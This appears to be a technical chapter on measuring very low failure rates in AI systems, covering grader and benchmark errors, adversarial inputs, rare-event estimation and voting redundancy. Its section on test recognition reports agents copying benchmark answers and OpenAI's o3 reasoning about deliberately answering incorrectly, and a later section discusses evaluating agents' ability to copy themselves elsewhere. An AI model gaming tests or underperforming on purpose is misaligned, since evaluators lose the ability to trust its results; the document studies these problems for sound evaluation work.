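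### False alarms from the grader

When a system is very reliable, most of its recorded failures may be mistakes by the grader. Suppose an agent fails on one task in 10,000, and the grader catches every failure but also rejects one correct result in 1,000. In 30,000 trials, the grader records about 3 real failures and 30 false ones, so about 91 percent of the recorded failures are grading mistakes.

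*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education and uses language models to grade their output. Once real failures became rare, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produced far more false alarms than real ones, and more than the analysts could handle. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, 99 percent of the alarms would be false. MagicSchool made its 21 graders less sensitive and used a collection of severe failures to check that they still caught the worst cases.

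*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation between true and recorded success. If θ is the true success rate, the recorded rate is on average

θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the share of correct results that the grader accepts and q₀ is the share of wrong results that it rejects. The direction of the error depends on how good the system is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a grader that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. By the formula, this grader overstates the accuracy of systems that are right less than 75 percent of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones. A system with three nines would score 89.9 percent.

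Testers can correct for this by having people label a sample of results, estimating q₁ and q₀ from the sample, and solving the formula for θ. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead. If the grader flags a share t of real failures and a share f of correct results, a limit of α on the true failure rate becomes a limit on the flagged rate of

f + (t − f)α

Both corrections work reasonably well for a system that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time, but they become impractical at four nines. Suppose a grader flags 80 percent of real failures and 0.1 percent of correct results. It would flag 0.1 percent of a perfect system's results and 0.108 percent of the results from a system exactly at the four-nines limit. To tell these apart, testers need to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.004 percentage points, which would require people to check some 2.4 million correct results.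 It takes much less work for people to recheck the 30 or so flagged results from a 30,000-trial test.

### Failures that the grader misses

Rechecking the flagged results removes false alarms, but it doesn't find failures that the grader accepted. Those are among the other 29,970 results, and people would have to read nearly all of them to find a handful. Missed failures also make a bad system look good, so they don't prompt anyone to investigate the way false alarms do.

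If the grader misses failures at random, the error is modest, since missing half of them overstates reliability by only 0.3 of a nine. But graders often miss one kind of failure every time. If an agent gives customers false information on 1 percent of tasks, and the grader checks only the database, the test can run forever without recording one of these failures.

τ-bench's graders mainly check whether an agent left the database in the right state and completed the task. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked at what happened along the way, including whether the agent followed policy, described the policy correctly, reported data accurately and really did what it told the customer it had done. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks. Between 27 and 78 percent of the recorded successes involved a violation. The share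 of tasks that an agent got right in all of four attempts was 18 to 58 percent by the benchmark's own standard and 2 to 24 percent once violations counted as failures.

These figures come mostly from another fallible grader, GPT-5, although Cao and colleagues also examined 131 cases by hand. They also depend on which requirements count, because a customer may not mind a small misstatement about policy if the refund arrives. But if one in four recorded successes breaks a requirement that matters to the company, a perfect benchmark score means 75 percent reliability, or about half a nine.

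Code that passes its tests may also be unacceptable in real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Some of the code was hard to read or ignored the project's standards. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the customer asked for working code or for code that a team can maintain.

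Measuring how often a grader misses failures requires failures to test it on, and a reliable system produces very few, so testers can plant some. If a grader catches all of 29 planted failures, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses at most 10 percent of failures of that kind. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested official graders this way, for example by removing one added line from a correct software fix or leaving out an agent's last change to a database. However, planted failures may be easier to spot than the ones a capable model produces.

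Zhang and colleagues also had AI agents write new graders, which would make testing much cheaper. They measured how well these graders agreed with the official verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best system scored 0.79 on customer service tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It mostly erred by rejecting correct work, which is less dangerous than accepting incorrect work, but its agreement was far too low to support a claim of even three nines.

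In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the testing equipment and the grader now limited what a test could show. If an assessor sees a 2 percent chance that the grader cannot detect an important kind of failure, then in the worst case the assessor can have at most 98 percent confidence in the result, and another million trials with the same grader would not raise that limit.

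### Errors in the benchmarks

Public benchmarks contain many mistakes, and τ-bench's airline tasks are the best-documented case. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in the official solutions to 24 of the 50 tasks. One solution had the agent give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allowed this only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking. An agent that followed the policy failed. *SABER* also judged the instructions for 31 tasks too vague. After the corrections, GPT-5's success rate rose from 45.3 to 78.9 percent.

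Kirgis and colleagues checked the same tasks separately and found problems in 25. Removing those tasks raised the average share that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. These averages imply that agents completed under 2 percent of the faulty tasks in all five attempts, so nearly half the benchmark produced failures almost regardless of how good the agent was.

Careful reviewers in the two audits disagreed about whether nine of the 50 tasks were sound. Both lists include the same 20 tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues list four that Kirgis and colleagues do not, and Kirgis and colleagues list five that Cuadron and colleagues do not. A test cannot measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 if people disagree about the right result on almost one task in five.

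Coding benchmarks also contain errors, even after expensive reviews. Zhang and colleagues write that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68 percent. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the rest, and a year later researchers found that 26 of them had tests that accepted wrong solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, which comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every solution from a perfect programmer, that programmer would score about 84 percent, close to the best score at the time, 80.9 percent.

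OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others accept incomplete work. The best models score 80.3 percent, so they must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. These flaws raise the score on some tasks and lower it on others, and the errors may not cancel out.

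Some benchmarks grade solutions more accurately than others. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit in which the company Datacurve used a language model to recheck results on 30 tasks each from two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 24 percent of correct ones, while DeepSWE's accepted 0.3 percent and rejected 1.1 percent. That is a large improvement for comparing models that often fail, but if a model is 99.99 percent reliable, a false-rejection rate of 1.1 percent would still mean about 110 false failures for every real one.

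Vendrow and colleagues tried to build tests on which a perfect score is possible. They took 15 older benchmarks that most researchers considered solved, gave the questions to several leading models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. They call the revised tests "platinum" benchmarks.

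On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answers had caused more than half of the recorded errors. Cleaning the benchmarks cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K. On the Winograd benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so most of those errors were real. Researchers had tended to dismiss the last few percent of errors as noise, but the cleaned benchmarks show that models were also making simple mistakes. Even the best model in the January 2025 comparison, a version of OpenAI's o1, made errors on four of the 14 text benchmarks.

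Platinum benchmarks solve only part of the problem. The cleaned SVAMP set has 273 questions, so a perfect score supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.1 percent, just short of two nines. The method also misses any faulty question on which every model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key. Removing ambiguous questions makes the grading more accurate but the test less like real use, since customers ask ambiguous questions too. A company would need to test separately how a model handles those.

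### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, a problem engineers can normally rule out for a pump or a shutdown program. Test prompts may look artificial, or the benchmark may be on the internet. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that found the dataset containing their test questions. The agents identified it in their reasoning as "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and copied the answers. Copied answers don't measure how the agents would do on questions whose answers are not online.

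A model can also do worse on purpose. In tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that scoring too well on science questions would count against it and that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". Kirgis and colleagues cite other runs in which o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. Someone who saw only the final answers would be unable to tell those runs from ones in which o3 never considered underperforming.

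These examples show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. Counting mentions of a test in a model's written reasoning would give only a lower limit on its frequency, because a model can act on a clue without writing about it. Recognising a test undermines the evidence only if the model then acts differently.

The possible loss is easy to calculate. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If it recognises a share a of the trials, only the remaining n(1 − a) provide evidence, and a clean test supports a failure probability of about

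3 / (n(1 − a))

If a model recognises 90 percent of 30,000 trials as tests, only the other 3,000 effectively count as evidence about real use, which supports three nines instead of four. If it recognises 99 percent, 300 trials remain, which supports two nines. If it recognises all of them, the test gives no evidence about real use. These figures are optimistic if the trials the model fails to recognise are unusual in some other way.

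Tests made from real demands, with realistic tools and data, are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Developers can also compare the test result with a graded random sample of live use. If a model that passed a test for four nines fails once in 1,000 demands in live use, a sample of about 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. That sample is a tenth the size of the original test, but collecting it requires first releasing the model to at least some users.

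### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The calculations so far assume a fixed mix of demands. But an attacker studies the system and sends whatever is most likely to make it fail, so the mix depends on the system's weaknesses. If one natural input in a million causes a failure, random testing supports a claim of almost six nines, but an attacker who finds such an input can send it every time. If attackers then account for one demand in 1,000, the system has three nines at best. That figure can change overnight when someone publishes a successful attack, so there is no fixed failure probability for a test to estimate.

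Repeated tries make small chances large. The table gives the chance that at least one try succeeds, if the tries are independent.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | practically certain |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 tries below 1 percent, a system needs six nines of reliability per try. Real attackers may succeed more often than the table shows because they learn from each attempt, or less often because similar attempts tend to fail together.

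Published attack rates are hard to interpret because the same average can describe different risks. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. An average success rate of 1 percent could mean that every attack works 1 percent of the time, or that one attack in 100 always works and the rest never do. After 100 tries of each attack, about 63 percent of the attacks would have worked at least once in the first case, but still only 1 percent in the second. However, an attacker who is free to switch between attacks would soon find the one that always works. A rate in a system card, the safety document that a laboratory publishes with a new model, is therefore useful only if readers also know how many tries the attackers had and whether they could adapt. Even then, the rate applies only to the attacks that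 the testers thought of.

Ordinary customers can also put pressure on an agent. In 13 of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged sound, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the airline's policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo looked about equally reliable when measured by success in all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The simulated customers were persistent but did not search systematically for weaknesses, as a determined fraudster would. The robustness scores for reworded requests don't measure this risk either, because Rabanser and colleagues designed them to represent natural variation, not attacks.

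### What certified robustness guarantees

For some attacks, a mathematical proof can replace trial and error. A classifier is certifiably robust at an input if there is a proof that no change to that input smaller than a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. The proof covers every such change, including ones no tester has thought of, so it holds however many times an attacker tries.

Randomised smoothing is a widely used method for images. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the smoothed system returns the most common label. If σ is the strength of the noise, and p is a lower limit, greater than one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, the answer cannot change within a distance of

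σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The number of trials also limits this guarantee, because p is estimated from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 at 99.9 percent confidence, and the guaranteed distance is 2.5σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the distance is 3.8σ, so a hundred times as much computing extends it by about half. At this confidence level, the certificate also has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

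The guarantee covers only small changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and noise of strength 0.25, 100,000 matching labels give a guarantee that holds up to a distance of 0.95. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows every value to change at once by a little over half a brightness level out of 255. Turning one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.7, so the guarantee does not cover it.

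A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, only that it stays the same. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be perfectly robust but useless. Researchers therefore report the share of test images on which the answer is both correct and certified, but whether that share holds in real use depends on how well the test images represent it.

The approach is hardest to apply to agents that read text. An attacker who controls a web page can replace all its words, so a guarantee against small changes doesn't cover the attack. A useful guarantee would have to cover anything the page might contain, and providing one would probably require limiting what the agent can do after reading the page.

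## Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

Random testing is an expensive way to measure a rare failure, because nearly every trial succeeds and each success adds very little information. If a system fails with probability p, n independent trials produce about np failures, and that count typically varies by about √(np) from one test to the next. The relative standard error, which is the typical size of the error as a share of p, is therefore about

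1 / √(np)

Reducing the relative standard error of a failure-rate estimate to 10 percent takes about 100 failures, which means a million trials at four nines and ten million at five. A zero-failure test for four nines needs only about 30,000 trials, but it gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. It can't show whether a fix halved that rate or which of two very good models is better.

Researchers have found ways to estimate how often rare failures happen from far fewer trials. Each method replaces some of the trials with an assumption about failures nobody has seen.

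### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests more often where failures are likely, then corrects the estimate for the extra testing. Suppose 1 percent of the requests to a customer service agent involve a foreign currency. The agent gets 1 percent of those wrong and never fails on other requests, so its failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The testers don't know these rates, but they suspect that currency requests are risky and make them half of the test.

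They draw 20,000 requests, 10,000 of each kind, and see about 100 failures, all on currency requests. These requests are 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 0.02 of a failure. The weighted total is 2, and dividing it by 20,000 gives the correct failure rate, 1 in 10,000. The relative standard error is 10 percent, as it would be with a million ordinary trials.

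In general, if P(x) is the probability of input x in real use, Q(x) is its probability in the test, and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

On average, this gives the true failure probability for any choice of Q, as long as every input that can cause a failure has some chance of being in the test. But a bad choice of Q can make a single estimate badly wrong. Suppose the agent also fails on one ordinary request in 10,000, which almost doubles its true failure probability. There is a 37 percent chance that it fails on none of the 10,000 ordinary requests in the test. In that case the estimate would be about half the true value, yet the standard error calculated from the same results would still be only 10 percent. If the agent did fail on one ordinary request, that failure would count as much as 99 currency failures.

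Testers can limit this problem with defensive sampling, which draws a fixed share of the test inputs from the ordinary mix. If that share is 10 percent, no single failure can count as more than ten failures.

### Learning where failures are likely

Testers often have no idea which inputs are risky. The cross-entropy method learns this from the failures it finds, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to language models. They turned nine school maths problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions, and a formula gives the right answer to every one. The method works as follows:

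1. Draw a batch of problems, at first with every value equally likely in every blank.
2. Run the model and keep the problems it gets wrong.
3. For each blank, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, weighting each failure by P/Q as before.
4. Move the sampling probabilities part of the way towards those shares, and draw the next batch.
5. After the last round, mix in some ordinary sampling as a defence and calculate the importance sampling estimate.

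Kim and colleagues used ten rounds and moved a tenth of the way each time. If one value appears in every failure and starts at 1 in 30 of the sample, its share rises to about 66 percent. The method is named after cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. Each update is meant to reduce the mismatch between the test distribution and an ideal one that would contain only failures.

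The study tested three small models and took the majority answer from between 4 and 24 runs on each problem, counting ties as failures. Voting removes many of a model's occasional errors, and the errors that remain tend to recur on the same inputs. In three cases that Kim and colleagues highlight, a single value accounted for more than 80% of the failures.

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
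|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Mixing sugar and water in a ratio | 1 part water | 86% | Converts cups into teaspoons for no reason |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | Counting blue balls | 2/7 of the balls | 82% | Works out 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harvesting fruit | 35 units of land | 81% | Gets 35 × 43 wrong |

Kim and colleagues compared how many problems each method needed for an equally narrow 99 percent confidence interval. The largest reduction was a factor of 156, for Gemini on the fruit problem with 16 votes. With four votes on the same problem, there was almost no reduction. The 16-vote factor fell from 156 to 85 when the share of ordinary sampling rose from 10 to 30 percent. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with results at the largest number of votes, the median reduction was a factor of 4.6, and at least one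 combination showed no reduction.

These factors count each problem as one inference, although 16 votes take 16 runs of the model. Both methods need the same number of votes per problem, so the ratio is fair, but the actual number of runs is much higher than the number of inferences counted. To limit the computation needed for the comparison, Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and drew the votes from those instead of running the models again.

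The study aimed for five nines, but the lowest error rate it measured was 0.017 percent, or 3.8 nines. Its estimates were most useful for error rates of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent. On the hardest template, one model failed 12.5 percent of the time. The factor of 156 came from a case with an error rate of 0.095 percent, which is three nines. Kim and colleagues also write that going from five nines to three means an order of magnitude more failures, but the increase is two orders of magnitude.

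Nine of the 27 combinations of model and template produced no failures in about 100,000 problems, and Kim and colleagues left them out of the comparison. Those nine are the ones that might have reached five nines. The method uses failures to adjust its sampling probabilities, so a batch without any leaves them unchanged. At five nines, ten batches of 1,000 problems would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure. Batches of 100,000 would usually include at least one, but ten of them would take a million problems, which is still a tenth of what plain sampling would need for 10 percent precision.

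For models with enough failures, the estimates were precise enough to reveal differences an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one template with 16 votes, the failure rate was 0.025 percent for gpt-oss, 0.033 percent for Gemini and 0.061 percent for Qwen. All three have more than three nines, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. These rates weight every value in a template equally, so someone who often works with sevenths would see a different rate.

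### Rare answers to a single request

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often this happens. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. They used a version of the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to alter the model.

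The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. For example, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while a plain sample of 500 answers would contain no harmful ones 95 percent of the time. They also used the method to estimate how often models flatter users or invent facts.

Testing each request once can miss most of this risk. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

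The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have, and it depends on another language model to recognise harmful answers. Its estimates are also hard to confirm at the lowest probabilities. Angell and colleagues checked theirs against 10,000 plain samples. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one harmful answer on average, so by the formula above the check has a relative standard error of about 100 percent.

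### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without any failures can still show how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability among many more queries.

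The forecast relies on a regular pattern in the most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for the highest scores it roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The worst of n queries should have a score that about one query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

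ψ = −(ln n + b) / a

Suppose in a test of 1,000 queries, about one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The test would probably produce no failures. The line implies that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

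Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

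However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by at most one order, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

In all these experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications for it, and they leave both problems to future work.

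The method can fail even without such changes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although it extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050.

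Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the highest scores continue along a straight line, but the line may bend upwards or downwards. The other is that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but a service that handles ten billion will receive about a hundred. The line fitted to the test then describes only the other prompts, so the forecast is too low.

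Their remedy was to fine-tune models to make the forecasts more accurate, while discouraging changes that would make the worst cases worse. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. The training needs a large dataset that includes the rare kinds of input, so there is little reason to expect it to help with kinds that nobody has collected.

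More accurate elicitation probabilities should also improve the forecasts. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their importance sampling estimates and predicted the worst-case risk on new queries well. But they used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the other 70 percent, which is much easier than predicting the worst case among a thousand times as many requests.

### Estimating from a model's internals

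The methods so far need inputs that cause a failure or come close to causing one, and sometimes neither kind can be found. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random. Similarly, someone who understands how a model works may be able to estimate the probability of a failure without seeing one.

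Wu and Hilton tested this idea on very small language models with one, two and four layers. They tried to estimate the probability that a random input would make the model choose a particular next word or word fragment. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on eight kinds of random input, such as English words or Python code, with 4.3 billion inputs of each kind.

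One method splits the model's last internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose an output requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs once in 10,000 inputs. A sample of 65,000 inputs should contain six or seven cases of each but will almost certainly not contain both together. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an estimate of 1 in 100 million. This is like pairing every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into more than 4 billion combinations. The estimate will be too low if the unusual values tend to occur together and too high if they tend to exclude each other.

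In these experiments, importance sampling that searched for inputs leading to the target word was more accurate than the methods based on the model's internals, and the best methods of both types beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still thought the methods based on internals were promising, because searching for inputs fails when the relevant ones are too hard to find.

They also adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. For the rarest words, the search for inputs often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. The method that splits the internal state avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words.

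Parulekar and Liu propose multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. Their method starts with a sample of internal states and scores each by how close the target word is to being the model's choice. It discards the states that score below a threshold, replaces them with copies of the others, changes the copies slightly, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each threshold.

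The best method depends on which errors matter more. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. A company might prefer that bias when deciding whether a model is safe to release, but perhaps not when deciding which of a thousand possible failures to investigate.

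Even the "true" probabilities in these experiments are uncertain. When the probability is one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases, so the relative standard error is 48 percent. A larger limitation is that these experiments differ from real use. The models have at most four layers, the inputs are strings of randomly chosen words, and the "failure" is a single word. Parulekar and Liu also warn that some of the internal states their method creates may not correspond to any possible text. They present the method's estimates as a diagnostic aid, not a guarantee of safety.

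### Testing a task in parts

Another way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to break a long task into stages and test each stage separately. Evaluators do this to find out whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as copying itself to another computer. In this case, the safety failure is the agent completing the whole task. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier stages already done, and record whether it passes.

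Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published evaluation of this kind. The task had four stages, and an agent failed all ten attempts at each. If the agent has the same chance p of passing each stage, the 40 failures show with 97.5 percent confidence that p is at most 8.8 percent, by the same formula as in a zero-failure test. The chance of passing all four stages in a row is then at most p⁴, or 0.006 percent. If the chances differ between stages but fit the 40 results equally well, their product is smaller.

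The risk in real use depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the agent has to restart from the first stage, it must pass four stages in a row to complete the task. In 169 attempts, each at a single stage, such a run could begin at 166 points. Multiplying 166 by 0.006 percent gives a total risk of just under 1 percent. A computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, it needs only four passes in total. At a pass rate of 8.8 percent, its chance of finishing the task is 0.8 percent within 10 attempts and 1.2 percent within 11, so the same 40 results support a limit of 1 percent on that chance only up to 10 attempts. With 169 attempts, the agent would finish more than 99.9 percent of the time.

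The difference grows with the number of attempts. Suppose evaluators want to show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-stage task in a million attempts. They would need about 1,200 failed test attempts if each setback erases all progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that saves its files as it works is closer to the second case.

Testing the stages separately can make a small test look very informative. If the agent had instead attempted the whole task 40 times and never completed it, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 8.8 percent on its chance of success per try, about 1,500 times as high as the limit from testing the stages. The limit from the stages is lower because the four pass rates are multiplied, which is valid only if the agent's chance of passing a stage in real use is never higher than in the test,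 whatever has happened before.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this assumption. Suppose that in 8.8 percent of its real campaigns, the agent has a tool that lets it pass every stage. It would complete the task in those campaigns, yet 40 separate tests under the same conditions would still have a 2.5 percent chance of showing no passes. The agent may also find a route that avoids one of the stages, or reach a stage in a better position than the one the evaluators prepared. Multilevel splitting also multiplies probabilities, but it avoids this last problem when it starts each level from states the system has reached by itself.

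### Failures that nobody has seen

All these methods can be wrong about failures unlike those in the test, but for different reasons.

| Method | What it assumes about failures nobody has seen |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The test samples every important kind of failure often enough to find it |
| Cross-entropy method | Any important failures still to be found involve values that the method has learned to sample often, or turn up in the ordinary part of the sample |
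| Extrapolation from near misses | The worst cases continue the trend in the test and come from kinds of input that the test contains |
| Estimation from internals | The assumed pattern of internal states holds far beyond the states in the sample |
| Testing in parts | The agent has no other route, and its chance of passing a stage in use is never higher than in the test |

Trials drawn at random from real use can put an upper bound on the risk from unknown kinds of failure without these assumptions, provided the grader recognises the failures. Suppose testers use the cross-entropy method on a million inputs and draw 10 percent of them from the ordinary mix. If none of those 100,000 inputs causes a new kind of failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the total probability of such failures. The testers may know the rate of familiar failures much more precisely, but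 they can't claim more than about 4.5 nines overall. To claim five nines, they would need at least 300,000 ordinary trials, the same number as a zero-failure test requires.

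## Whether voting, checking and abstaining can add nines

Better sampling makes a failure rate cheaper to measure but leaves the rate itself unchanged. Redundancy is an attempt to lower it by combining several modest components into a more reliable system. Suppose three models answer every question and the system returns the majority answer. If each model fails with probability p and the failures are independent, exactly two models fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The system therefore fails with probability

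3p² − 2p³

If three models are each right 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together 0.0298 percent of the time. A majority vote would therefore be right about 99.97 percent of the time, which raises reliability from two nines to about 3.5. Supporting this claim would also take fewer trials if each model were tested separately. Showing two nines takes 299 failure-free trials per model, or about 900 for all three, while showing 99.97 percent for the whole system takes about 10,000.

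Both advantages depend on the models failing independently. Suppose each model is right 99 percent of the time, and 30 percent of its failures happen on questions that all three get wrong. Those questions make up 0.3 percent of the total, and voting cannot correct them. The table gives the results at this accuracy for different shares of failures common to all three.

| Share of failures common to all three models | System failure probability | Nines |
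|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030% | 3.5 |
| 1% | 0.039% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 0.12% | 2.9 |
| 30% | 0.31% | 2.5 |
| All | 1% | 2.0 |

Adding models does not help if they all have the same failures. If γ is the fraction of failures common to all of them, voting can add at most −log₁₀(γ) nines. That limit is about half a nine when γ is 30 percent and one nine when it is 10 percent.

### Why tests cannot establish independence

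In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a control program run once a second, and each fails on one execution in a million. The chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be anything from zero to about 1 percent if they do not.

A long test without joint failures does not prove that versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independent versions would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, but the real rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have a 92 percent chance of seeing no joint failures. They might then assume independence and claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times as high.

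A majority vote among three versions fails whenever any two of them fail together, so the system fails at least as often as each pair does. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show the same for every pair, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can never confirm that the versions in an extremely reliable system fail independently, though they can disprove independence for systems that fail fairly often.

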